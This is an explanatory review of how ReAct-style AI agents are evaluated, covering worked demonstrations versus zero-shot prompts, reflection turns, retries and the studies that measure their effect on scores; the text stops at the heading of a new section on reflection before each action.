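# Reflection Turns and Zero-Shot Prompting in Evaluations of ReAct-Style AI Agents

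## The reason-act-observe loop and the choices an evaluator makes

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation. In an agent, part of that continuation is a request for an action, such as searching the web, running a command, or opening a file. A program carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from the extended text. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps. In the most common version, ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting"), the model also writes a line or two of reasoning before it acts.

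Governments, companies and academic researchers run agents on sets of tasks to measure what the underlying models can do. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe agent evaluations as tests in which a model tackles a complex problem, such as debugging software, by calling tools over many turns and responding to the results. Besides supplying the tasks, the evaluator writes the prompt and decides whether it contains solved examples for the model to imitate and whether the agent gets extra turns to review its own work. Either decision can change the score even if the model stays the same, so the score reflects both the model and the test conditions.

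### Scaffolds, tool calls and trajectories

The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model. It consists of the prompt, the tools, the rules for what stays in the model's context as the text grows, the control flow and the stopping rule. To use a tool, the model only writes a call that names the tool and supplies its inputs, and the scaffold executes every call.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* illustrates the exchange with a question about the weather in Paris. An application sends the model the question and a description of a tool named `get_weather`. The model responds with a call to `get_weather` with the input "Paris". The application runs its own code, gets a temperature of 25 degrees, and sends this back along with the question, the tool description and the earlier call. The model then answers the user, or makes another call if the task needs one.

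A trajectory, which many evaluators call a transcript, is the full record of one attempt, including every piece of reasoning, every action and every result. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, analysed 6,390 trajectories, many equivalent to dozens of pages of text. It looked for behaviour that a pass rate doesn't show, such as refusals and faulty tool use.

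### One episode, step by step

Yao, Zhao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google introduced the ReAct method in *ReAct* (2022). One of their test sets was HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. They gave the model three actions. *Search* returns the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia page, or five similar page names if the page does not exist. *Lookup* returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, like the find function in a browser. *Finish* submits an answer. These tools were deliberately weaker than the search engines of the time, so that the model had to work out in words what to look for next.

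One question in their prompt is about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (a period of mountain building) reaches. The episode runs as follows.

1. The first thought is a plan: search for the Colorado orogeny, find the area its eastern sector extends into, then find how high that area lies. The action is a search for "Colorado orogeny". The observation is a short description of mountain building in Colorado and its surroundings.
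2. Nothing in that passage concerns an eastern sector, and the second thought records the fact. The action is a lookup of "eastern sector". It returns one sentence, which places the eastern sector in the High Plains. That is the first hop.
3. For the second hop the agent needs the elevation of the High Plains, so it searches for "High Plains". The result is of little use, because the name covers two distinct land regions.
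4. The fourth thought narrows the query, and the agent searches for "High Plains (United States)". The page gives a rise from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet, from east to west.
5. The fifth thought states the answer and the agent calls *finish* with it.

In step 4, the agent recovers from a failed search within the ordinary loop, without a separate instruction to review its progress. Yao and colleagues wrote this episode by hand as a demonstration, a worked example of a solved task included in the prompt for the model to imitate.

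### The loop in symbols

Yao and colleagues also give the loop a formal statement. At step *t* the agent receives an observation oₜ from the environment and takes an action aₜ from a set A of possible actions. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) assigns a probability to each action given the context cₜ, which is everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In the Wikipedia task, A holds the searches, the lookups and the possible final answers. ReAct enlarges this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action âₜ that belongs to L is a thought. It leaves the environment untouched and brings back no observation. Its whole effect is to lengthen the context:

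cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought can therefore help only because the model conditions its later output on it. The fourth thought in the orogeny episode states that the agent needs the page on the American High Plains, which makes a search for that page more likely, but it adds no new fact about Colorado.

The same holds for any text in which a model assesses its own work, which is formally another element of L wherever it comes in the run. A self-critique can reorganise what is already in the context, but new evidence has to come from outside, for instance from a failed test or a grader's verdict that the scaffold passes along. Much of the disagreement over whether reflection helps agents comes from differences in whether such evidence was present.

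### What the 2022 experiments found

The space of language, L, is unlimited, so a policy over it is hard to learn from scratch. Yao and colleagues therefore used a pretrained model, Google's PaLM-540B, and left its weights unchanged. They put six examples in the prompt for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, where the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little to decide. They chose the examples at random from the training data and found that adding more did not help. They stopped the agent after seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because longer runs did not help either.

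The comparison prompts used the same demonstrations with parts removed. The acting-only prompt omitted the thoughts. The chain-of-thought prompt omitted the actions and observations, so the model reasoned in writing but had no access to Wikipedia. A third prompt omitted all three, leaving only questions and answers. The scores below are the percentage of exactly matching answers for HotpotQA and accuracy for FEVER.

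| Prompt for PaLM-540B | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, falling back on the majority vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

Adding thoughts to acting raised scores modestly, by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. On HotpotQA, the ReAct agent still did slightly worse than the same model answering from memory. The best results came from combining methods, with one taking over when the other gave no answer or gave one with too little agreement.

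A hand count of 200 trajectories explains part of this. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures under chain of thought and none of those under ReAct. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought, including a pattern specific to ReAct in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Later researchers hoped that a deliberate pause for review would fix problems like these, where the agent gets stuck or fails to recover from a poor search.

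The larger gains came on tasks with long sequences of actions. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does household chores, such as examining a paper under a desk lamp, in a simulated house that may have more than 50 locations. With two demonstrations per prompt, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 unseen games, compared with 45% for the best acting-only prompt and 37% for BUTLER, a system trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. On WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, ReAct with one demonstration bought a fully suitable item in 40.0% of 500 cases, compared with 30.1% for acting only and 59.6% for human experts.

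Yao and colleagues ran ALFWorld six times, varying the selection and order of demonstrations drawn from the same three per task type. ReAct beat acting-only prompting in every trial, which they took as a sign of robustness. The ranking of the two methods was robust, but ReAct's absolute scores varied from 48% to 71%, even though the model, method and games were held fixed. That 23-point spread is roughly as large as the gap between the best ReAct prompt and the best acting-only prompt. Other researchers have since disputed what in the demonstrations produced ReAct's advantage.

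The original method was few-shot, meaning that the prompt included one or more demonstrations. The thoughts sometimes assessed an observation, as in step 4 above, but the scaffold had no separate reflection turn for checking the answer before *finish*, and the agent could not try again after a wrong answer.

### What has changed since

In 2022, demonstrations taught the model both how to approach the task and how to write an action that a program could read. Developers have since moved the second lesson into training. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned (trained further on selected data) to recognise when a task needs a tool and to answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The developer now describes each tool in a fixed schema, and, according to OpenAI, the service inserts the descriptions into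 the prompt in a syntax the model was trained on. Such a model needs no example to learn the format of a call.

Training models to follow instructions had a similar effect. In 2022, Yao and colleagues repeated the ALFWorld test with a GPT-3 model and reached 78.4%, against 70.9% for PaLM-540B with the same prompts. They suggested that GPT-3's training to follow human instructions might be the reason. Models now commonly receive the ReAct procedure as an instruction. The prompt in *DeReAct* (2026) describes the cycle of thought, action and observation, requires exactly one thought and one action per response, and forbids planning several steps ahead. It includes a format template but no solved task. *DeReAct* uses the same wording for GAIA, whose questions call for web browsing and file reading, and for SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are real software faults.

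Many evaluators start from the ReAct agent in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework. This agent is also zero-shot, with instructions and tool descriptions but no demonstrations. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the default prompt instructs the model to reason before acting and to call a `submit` tool when it has an answer. If the model stops calling tools without submitting, the scaffold sends a message urging it to proceed. UK AISI recommends this agent as the baseline for more complex designs and adds that it can be surprisingly hard to beat by hand-tuning.

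Reasoning models have changed the thought step of the loop, because their developers train them to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, without being prompted to. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises users of its o-series models to leave out "think step by step", which may hinder the model, and to try a prompt without examples first. Reasoning models can also reason between tool calls. Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, gives the example of a request to compute the revenue from 150 sales at $50 and compare it with the monthly average. In one version, Claude reasons once at the start, then calls a calculator and a database in turn and answers. In the other, it reasons again after each result. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 can reason between tool calls without a special setting, though it may skip the reasoning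 when a request is simple.

"ReAct" therefore covers quite different arrangements. In DSPy, a framework for building language-model programs, the thought is an optional field that appears only when the model returns one (*ReAct and ReActV2*). In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran Inspect's ReAct agent on five recent models, all with reasoning mode off. His registered plan had specified reasoning on, but he changed this after its cost varied unpredictably between providers in pilot runs. Two evaluators can thus both report a zero-shot ReAct score for the same model even though one agent reasons at length after every tool result and the other does not.

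### Two choices, four switches

A reflection turn is a stretch of model output that assesses earlier observations or the agent's own work. It can come at three places in a run. Together with the choice about demonstrations, the evaluator's options look like this:

- Demonstrations
  - out (zero-shot): instructions + tool descriptions → task
  - in (few-shot): instructions + tool descriptions + solved examples → task
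- Reflection turns
  - before each action: tool result → assessment → next action
  - before submission: draft answer → check of the whole work → submit
  - after a finished attempt: failed attempt → written critique → new attempt

An evaluator can include or omit each of the three reflection turns and the demonstrations independently, which makes sixteen configurations for one model on one set of tasks. Few experiments vary more than one of these four choices.

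A scaffold can insert a separate reflection step before each action. UK AISI lists a critique or reflection step between a tool's result and the model's next output as one way to customise a loop in Inspect. A reasoning model may do something similar without being prompted, so the trajectory may still contain reflection even if the scaffold omits this step.

Reflection before submission often takes only a sentence in the prompt. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells the model, before it ends its turn, to check that the work fully satisfies the request and to finish any outstanding verification. The agent can still rerun a test or reopen a source at this point, so it may find evidence that the draft lacked.

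Reflection after a finished attempt requires a more complex scaffold. *Reflexion* (2023) has the model write a critique of a failed attempt and read it before trying again. In the version that *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses as a comparison, a separate call to Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the whole failed trajectory and writes at most five sentences, which the scaffold adds to the system prompt (the standing instructions) of a second trial. If the call returns nothing, the second trial runs without a critique. Scores from this setup are hard to interpret because the agent gets a second chance as well as a reflection, and a second chance alone may solve some tasks.

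An evaluator must also decide when an agent can retry. Inspect's ReAct agent gets one attempt by default. If the evaluator allows more, the task's scorer checks each submission, and the agent continues if it was wrong. UK AISI compares this to an engineer fixing a bug over several tries, guided by tests. The comparison holds when the agent's user would have such tests. If the scorer instead uses a hidden correct answer, retries end as soon as an attempt matches an answer the agent could not know in real use. This is called gold-label stopping, and it produces a score close to pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of *k* attempts.

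### Why an evaluator has to choose

None of these settings has a neutral value, because an agent needs some prompt and some stopping rule, and a framework's defaults are choices somebody else made. Choosing them well is part of elicitation, the effort after training to bring out what a model can do through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further fine-tuning. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, safety testers do this mainly because a tester who makes little effort may underestimate what skilled or malicious users could get from the same model.

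Comparing models requires identical conditions for all of them, but finding out the most that one model can do requires adapting the conditions to that model, since a prompt that suits it badly reveals little about its abilities. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), partly resolves this conflict by separating how outputs are scored from how models produce them. Scoring should always be the same across models, while the way models produce outputs should be as uniform as the purpose of the test requires. It covers automated tests in general and leaves the design of agent scaffolds to other documents, but the distinction applies to agents too. The guidance also warns that tuning can overfit to the test tasks and overstate what a model can do.

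Reflection is a case where the line is hard to draw in practice. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, sorts agent failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. If an agent submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, METR calls the failure "spurious", which makes it weak evidence about the agent's ability. Reminding the agent of its remaining budget and telling it to check would probably fix the problem. But if an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, the same guidelines class the failure as a trade-off, where a fix that helps on one set of tasks may hurt on another. METR presents these categories as informed guesses from experience, without experimental confirmation.

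## Worked examples in the prompt, and what happens without them

The 2022 ReAct prompt for ALFWorld, a household text game, consisted of a brief instruction to interact with a household to solve a task, two solved games, and the new task. It did not list the commands that the game accepts, so the model had to learn how to play from the two demonstrations or rely on general knowledge. Removing the demonstrations would have removed the rules as well as the advice. An agent that receives tool descriptions would lose less, though how much less depends on what the demonstrations contributed.

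### What one demonstration supplies

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) includes one of these demonstrations in full. The task is to find an apple and put it on a side table, in a kitchen with twenty listed places and appliances. The transcript follows.

1. A thought names the likely places for an apple (fridge, dining tables, side table, countertop, sink, bin) and proposes checking them one by one, starting with the fridge.
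2. The agent goes to the fridge, finds it closed, opens it, and sees a lettuce, a mug, a potato and a tomato.
3. It checks the three dining tables, the side table, the countertop and the sink, in the order of the list, and finds no apple.
4. The bin holds an apple, and the agent issues the command `take apple 3 from garbagecan 1`.
5. Another thought notes that the apple now has to go on the side table. The agent walks there and issues `put apple 3 in/on sidetable 1`, and the transcript ends.

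A model that reads this can pick up at least five things from it.

| What the demonstration supplies | Where it appears in the apple game | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | Every line is a bare command or a thought marked "think:" | A format instruction, or built-in tool calling |
| Tool syntax | The exact wording of `take … from …` and `put … in/on …` | A tool description |
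| Search strategy | Check likely places in order and open closed containers | A general instruction, or the model's own judgement |
| Plan for this type of task | Find, take, carry, put down | An instruction for the task type, or the model's own reasoning |
| When to stop | Nothing follows once the apple is in place | A `submit` tool, plus a task that states what counts as finished |

Tool descriptions fully replace demonstrations for teaching syntax, and models with built-in tool calling already know the format. But descriptions of `take` and `open` don't tell the model to look in likely places first, or to find, take, carry and put down an object in that order. Without demonstrations, the model has to work out this plan itself unless the evaluator writes it into the instructions. Agent evaluations are meant in large part to measure the ability to plan, so a demonstration that contains the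 plan makes the task easier and changes how the score should be interpreted.

### Changing the thoughts in the demonstrations

Verma and colleagues at Arizona State University tested which parts of the demonstrations produced ReAct's results. They edited only the demonstrations and left the rest of the original code and prompts unchanged. ALFWorld has six types of task: put an object somewhere, clean it, heat it, cool it, examine it under a lamp, or put two objects somewhere. In the standard prompt, both demonstrations are of the same type as the test game. The researchers ran GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct on 134 games per condition and, to save money, ran GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60, ten of each type. They ran the tests in April and May 2024, so all four models are now several generations old.

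The first set of edits changed where the thoughts appeared and what they contained. One version put all the thoughts before the first action. Another replaced every thought with the placebo "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Two others left out the usual thoughts about what to do next and added a pair of commands that failed. Only one of these two versions explained the failure. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

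| Thoughts in the demonstrations | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct, between actions | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| All at the start, no names of objects or places | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Steps in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Two failed commands, no explanation | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
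| Two failed commands, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that neither the placement of thoughts between actions nor their content explains ReAct's performance. The results for the three OpenAI models mostly fit this. All three did better with the thoughts at the start instead of between actions, and GPT-4 won 22 of 60 games (36.6%) with placebo thoughts and 14 (23.3%) with the real ones, though a gap that small could be chance. Claude 3 Opus fell from 34 wins to 18 with the placebo, which is hard to explain by chance, so the content of the thoughts did matter for this model.

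The placebo prompt also kept the actions, so it still showed an agent checking one place after another, picking up the apple and carrying it to the side table. The experiment therefore shows that spelling out a plan adds little for some models when the actions already reveal it, but not that those models could do without the plan.

A year later, the same group published a longer version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which revises the standard score of GPT-3.5-Instruct to 50.7%. It also adds the acting-only comparison from the original ReAct experiments, which uses the same demonstrations without the thoughts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 70.0% of games this way and 26.7% with ReAct. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did better without thoughts, at 34.3% against 27.6%. GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus did better with ReAct, by 7 and 13 points respectively.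 The paper's confidence intervals match samples of 100 games, so they are too narrow for the models that played 60, but GPT-4's 43-point gap is far larger than any reasonable margin of error.

One transcript suggests how thoughts can hurt an agent's performance. Asked to put a pencil on a shelf, a ReAct agent found the pencil, then decided it needed a different shelf because the first was empty. It rejected the second because a mug was already there, went on through more shelves, and finally considered leaving the pencil on a desk. When all the thoughts came at the start, the agent solved the same game. Commands that came straight after a thought were also often invalid, 40% of them in GPT-3.5-Instruct's games and about 80% in GPT-3.5-Turbo's.

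### Changing the task in the demonstrations

The second set of edits made the demonstrations less like the test game.

| The demonstrations show | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two games of the same type (standard) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Same type, other goal location, useless repeated steps | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Same type, shortest possible solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
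| Same type, synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Six games, one of each type | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One game of the same type, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Two games of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

When both demonstrations came from another type of task, every model's score fell to single digits. GPT-4 won none of its 60 games and Claude 3 Opus won four. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that the models were retrieving and adapting a similar solution from the prompt, with little reasoning of their own.

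Part of the collapse has a simpler explanation, which is that the agent wasn't shown all the commands it needed. The prompt didn't list the commands, so the agent could learn their syntax only from the demonstrations. The study paired heating games with demonstrations of putting objects down, which contain no command for heating anything. It paired games about putting objects down with demonstrations of examining them under a lamp, where the agent never has to put anything down. By this count, five of the six pairings lacked a command that the agent needed, and a careful human player would have been stuck as well.

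Two smaller tests on GPT-3.5-Instruct avoid this problem because their demonstrations contained every necessary command. When the demonstrations showed how to put one object somewhere but the task involved two, the model's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When they showed how to heat an object and put it away but the task was only to put one away, it fell from 18% to 0%. So this model depended on seeing the right plan, and missing syntax can't fully explain the drop in performance.

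One demonstration of the right type was often enough. With one matching and one unrelated game in the prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did about as well as with two matching games, and only GPT-3.5-Instruct lost more than half its score. The search strategy shown in the demonstrations mattered less than the plan. When the demonstrations went straight to the object without exploring, three of the models lost between 5 and 13 points, while GPT-4 more than doubled its score.

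The synonym test is the least reliable of the set. It replaced words such as "cabinet" with "cupboard" in the demonstrations but not in the game. In the study's printed prompt, it also replaced parts of longer words, so that the command `open` became `oballpointpen` and a potato became a "saucepanato". GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% may be due as much to a command the game could not parse as to unfamiliar vocabulary.

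### Why the original test looked robust

Yao and colleagues had called ReAct robust after trying six ALFWorld prompts, but each prompt included two example games of the type the model was about to play. Their test varied the kitchen and object in the examples, while the later test varied whether the model saw an example of the right kind of task.

Where the two studies overlap, they largely agree. Verma and colleagues' version with another goal location and some useless steps is close to what Yao and colleagues varied. It left three models' scores almost unchanged and lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 10 points. The original claim holds for evaluators who know each task's type in advance and have a matching demonstration ready. That is realistic for a game with six types of task, but much harder for a set of real software faults, where each task may need a different plan.

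The other part of the 2022 claim was that ReAct outperforms acting-only prompting. This was true for PaLM-540B, but the 2025 results show that it is not true for every model.

On WebShop, the simulated store, none of the six newer models that Bhambri and colleagues tested reached 10% under any prompt, compared with the original 40%. They suggest that the scores were lower because their random sample of shopping requests resembled the demonstration less. With scores this close to zero, and only 50 requests for two of the models, the differences between prompts mean little.

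Output format produced the most extreme results. Claude models scored 0% with the original ALFWorld prompt until Verma and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time, with no extra words. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo to 1%. GPT-4o scored zero under every version of the prompt because it wrote justifications around its commands, and the parser accepted only bare commands. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more lenient parser because they wanted to hold all models to the same standard. GPT-4o's zero therefore measures how well its habits fitted one text format, and is almost no evidence of whether it can do tasks such as finding an apple in a kitchen.

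### Taking the demonstrations out

None of these prompts removed the demonstrations altogether. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested their removal directly with *SWE-agent*, a system for repairing real software faults, on the 300 faults in SWE-bench Lite. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a small set of purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files, with short documentation and an error message whenever an edit broke the code's syntax. For comparison, they ran the same model with only a standard Linux shell. Both agents normally had a demonstration in the prompt.

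| GPT-4 Turbo agent | With demonstration | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built commands | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Linux shell only | 11.0% | 7.3% |

Without the demonstration, the agent with purpose-built commands solved five fewer of the 300 tasks, and the agent with a plain shell solved eleven fewer, losing a third of its successes. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, but the pattern fits Yang and colleagues' design principle that simple commands with concise documentation reduce the need for demonstrations. The interface made a bigger difference than the demonstration, since the agent with purpose-built commands and no demonstration still solved far more tasks than the shell agent with one.

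Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared documentation with demonstrations in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*. They renamed 200 commands from Google's cloud software so that the new names could not have appeared in any model's training data, then wrote 50 questions that each required at least two commands. They scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrong commands.

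| What GPT-3.5-Turbo received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 |
| Demonstrations only (best result) | 0.19 |
| Documentation only | 0.45 |
| Documentation and demonstrations | 0.42–0.44 |

A handful of demonstrations can cover only a few of 200 commands. In one case the model needed a rarely used option, `--port`, that no demonstration contained, and it invented `-P` by analogy with a familiar Linux command. With the documentation, it wrote the option correctly. Adding demonstrations to the documentation did not improve results. Results were similar on older test sets with 7 to 20 tools. Documentation alone did as well as 16 demonstrations on questions about tables, and as well as 12 on a task that compares pairs of images.

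Hsieh and colleagues had the model write a whole program before anything ran. The agent never had to read a result and adjust its plan, so the experiment tests syntax and simple planning but not search strategy or deciding when to stop. Longer documentation helped only up to about 600 words per command, after which scores dropped. That limit probably reflects the models of 2023.

Documentation can replace demonstrations only if it is accurate. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from tools with sparse or faulty descriptions. Its system calls each tool repeatedly, observes the output, rewrites the description and produces examples of correct use, all without labelled data. This improved the performance of both open and proprietary models. Fang and colleagues call the result zero-shot because no human supplied examples, but the model still sees examples of individual tool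 calls. An evaluator comparing two "zero-shot" scores should check whether the tool descriptions contain such examples, since they supply the same syntax a demonstration would.

### Demonstrations chosen for each task

If the match between demonstration and task matters this much, a scaffold can look for a matching demonstration for each task. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to send emails, make payments and do other errands through nine simulated apps. An agent first attempted 147 practice tasks, with retries, and a program checked its solutions. The 141 correct trajectories formed a library. A GPT-4o ReAct agent then received one or two trajectories from this library for each of 168 test tasks.

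| Demonstrations | Tasks solved | All three variants of a task solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One handwritten, the same for every task | 50.6% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One from the library, at random | 58.9% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| One from the library, most similar task | 64.0% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two from the library, chosen to complement each other | 65.8% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

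In AppWorld, a random trajectory raised the score by 24 points compared with no trajectory, whereas unrelated demonstrations had ruined performance in ALFWorld. A likely reason is that the AppWorld agent can look up every function in a documentation app, so it doesn't need a demonstration to learn which functions its task requires. Even an unrelated demonstration shows how to log in, read the documentation and finish a task. Using the most similar trajectory instead added another 5 points. On a harder set of 417 tasks, some involving apps that appear nowhere in the library, the best pair solved 38.7%, against 33.6% for the handwritten demonstration. The advantage was 5 points on these tasks and 15 on the ordinary ones, so much of the benefit depends on having solved a similar task before.

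Demonstrations take up context because a scaffold resends them at every step. Gupta and colleagues found that each extra trajectory added around 100,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, and that going from one trajectory to two raised the average cost by 40%. They also tried a cheaper alternative, which searched the library for thoughts similar to the agent's latest one and inserted only the matching step and the one after it. These snippets cost very little and usually helped, but they gave no further improvement when added to the best pair of full trajectories.

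In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) had an agent add its own successful games to its library of examples. The GPT-4o-mini agent started with 18 human-written ALFWorld examples, retrieved the six most relevant ones at each decision, and solved 73% of test games. It solved 84% after 100 practice games and 89% after 3,500, with no change to the model. Since the baseline also had examples, these gains measure the value of more and better examples over a fixed set. Giving examples to an agent that had none might have produced a larger or smaller gain.

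Successful trajectories were not always good examples. Some contained bad decisions that happened not to matter, and the agent repeated them in games where they did. Sarukkai and colleagues therefore gave each stored trajectory τ a quality score:

Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ fᵢ(τ)

The sums run over the practice tasks in which the scaffold retrieved τ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved task *i* and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the scaffold retrieved τ during that task. Q is thus a success rate weighted by how often the scaffold retrieved τ in each task. Keeping the best-scoring trajectory for each task, and periodically replacing the weakest of five parallel libraries with a copy of the strongest, raised ALFWorld success to 93%.

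Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o, while keeping the original 18 examples, raised the score from 73% to 88%. An evaluator who compared GPT-4o-mini with a large library of examples to GPT-4o with a small one would find almost no difference between the models. Bhambri and colleagues had measured 0% for GPT-4o on the same benchmark in their own setup, so the same model scored either 0% or 88% depending on the prompt and the software that read its commands.

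### Reasoning models

Agents built on GPT-4o gained from demonstrations, but reasoning models often lose accuracy when they see solved problems. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a library of 114,000, with full, high-quality solutions. One demonstration lowered accuracy on the mathematics by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On the science questions, one demonstration lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

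To locate the harm, Wang and colleagues split the process in two. A model given question *x* and demonstrations D first writes a chain of reasoning *z* and then an answer *y*:

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D)

The demonstrations can interfere with either the reasoning or the answer. Deleting them after the reasoning stage, so that the model answered from the input *x* and its reasoning *z* alone, partly restored accuracy. The score still stayed below the one without demonstrations, which means the demonstrations had already made the reasoning worse.

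Wang and colleagues describe two ways in which this happens. Sometimes the model treats a similar question as identical and copies steps from the solution. At other times it misses the useful part of the method. In one of their examples, the solved problem forbids certain pairs from being next to each other and lists every adjacent pair. In the new problem, no occupied chair in a row may have both neighbours occupied, so two people may sit together but three may not. The model carried over the stricter rule and forbade any two people from sitting together. Their example of copying is weaker. They count it as a mistake that the model copied the claim that two groups of digits must each add up to 18, but the claim is correct for the problem it was solving.

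The content of a demonstration can still be useful in another form. In a modified procedure, the model compares the old and new problems, writes down what carries over, and then solves the new one without seeing the old solution. This raised the mathematics score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34% to 48%. The reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points, which is less than one question on a 30-question exam.

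Other experiments mostly found similar results. In *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025), the accuracy of a small reasoning model on science questions fell steadily as the number of examples grew. Examples with only a question and an answer lowered accuracy the most, but long worked solutions from the model itself also lowered it. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning about everyday situations under altered rules. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 100% on this test without examples and between 88% and 98% with them. Several models that do not reason at length also lost accuracy when given examples, so the effect isn't confined to reasoning models.

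*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) is a partial exception. On an earlier edition of the mathematics exam, three sizes of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models (small models trained on the output of a larger one) scored best with one example in the prompt, while further examples rarely helped and often lowered scores. The finding that one example beat both none and several is more informative than the reported gains of up to 467% over a prompt that asks for a direct answer. A model can only improve by 467% if it started below 18%, so that figure mostly reflects a very weak baseline.

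OpenAI advises trying reasoning models without examples first, which fits most of these results. According to Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek evaluates its R1 model without demonstrations because they might do harm. Both positions concern reasoning in general. The experiments on reasoning models used single questions without tools, and the agent experiments used models that answer without long reasoning. A current reasoning model running as an agent might copy an unsuitable plan, as the small models did, or it might benefit from seeing how an unfamiliar environment works, as GPT-4o did, and neither group of experiments shows which effect is larger.

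### When an evaluator should include examples

A demonstration is easiest to justify when it contains information the agent can't get elsewhere, such as how to use a poorly documented tool or which conventions a checker enforces but the task does not state. AppWorld, for instance, fails an agent that completes its task but also changes something else, and a solved example shows what an acceptable solution looks like. A written rule might do this just as well, though none of these experiments compares the two. A rule would also take up less context and leave the planning to the model.

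Demonstrations are a poor choice when the tasks vary widely, because the agent may copy a plan that does not fit. They also use many tokens in long runs. Six ALFWorld games did not fit in GPT-3.5-Instruct's context. Current models have far more room, but the prompt at every step must still include the examples along with the agent's growing record of its own work. Retrieving examples similar to the task reduces the risk of a bad match, but an example that is too similar may reveal the answer.

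An evaluator who uses demonstrations should also report a run without them. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), a study of open models up to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, compares altered examples with both the original examples and none. Both comparisons are necessary because an altered example can do worse than the original and still be better than none. For an agent, the same design would compare runs with a matching demonstration, a demonstration from another type of task, and no demonstration, all with identical tool descriptions. If the score drops only when there is no demonstration, the agent probably needed information about the environment. If the agent scores lower with an unrelated demonstration than with none, it is copying the demonstration.

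## Reflection written before each action

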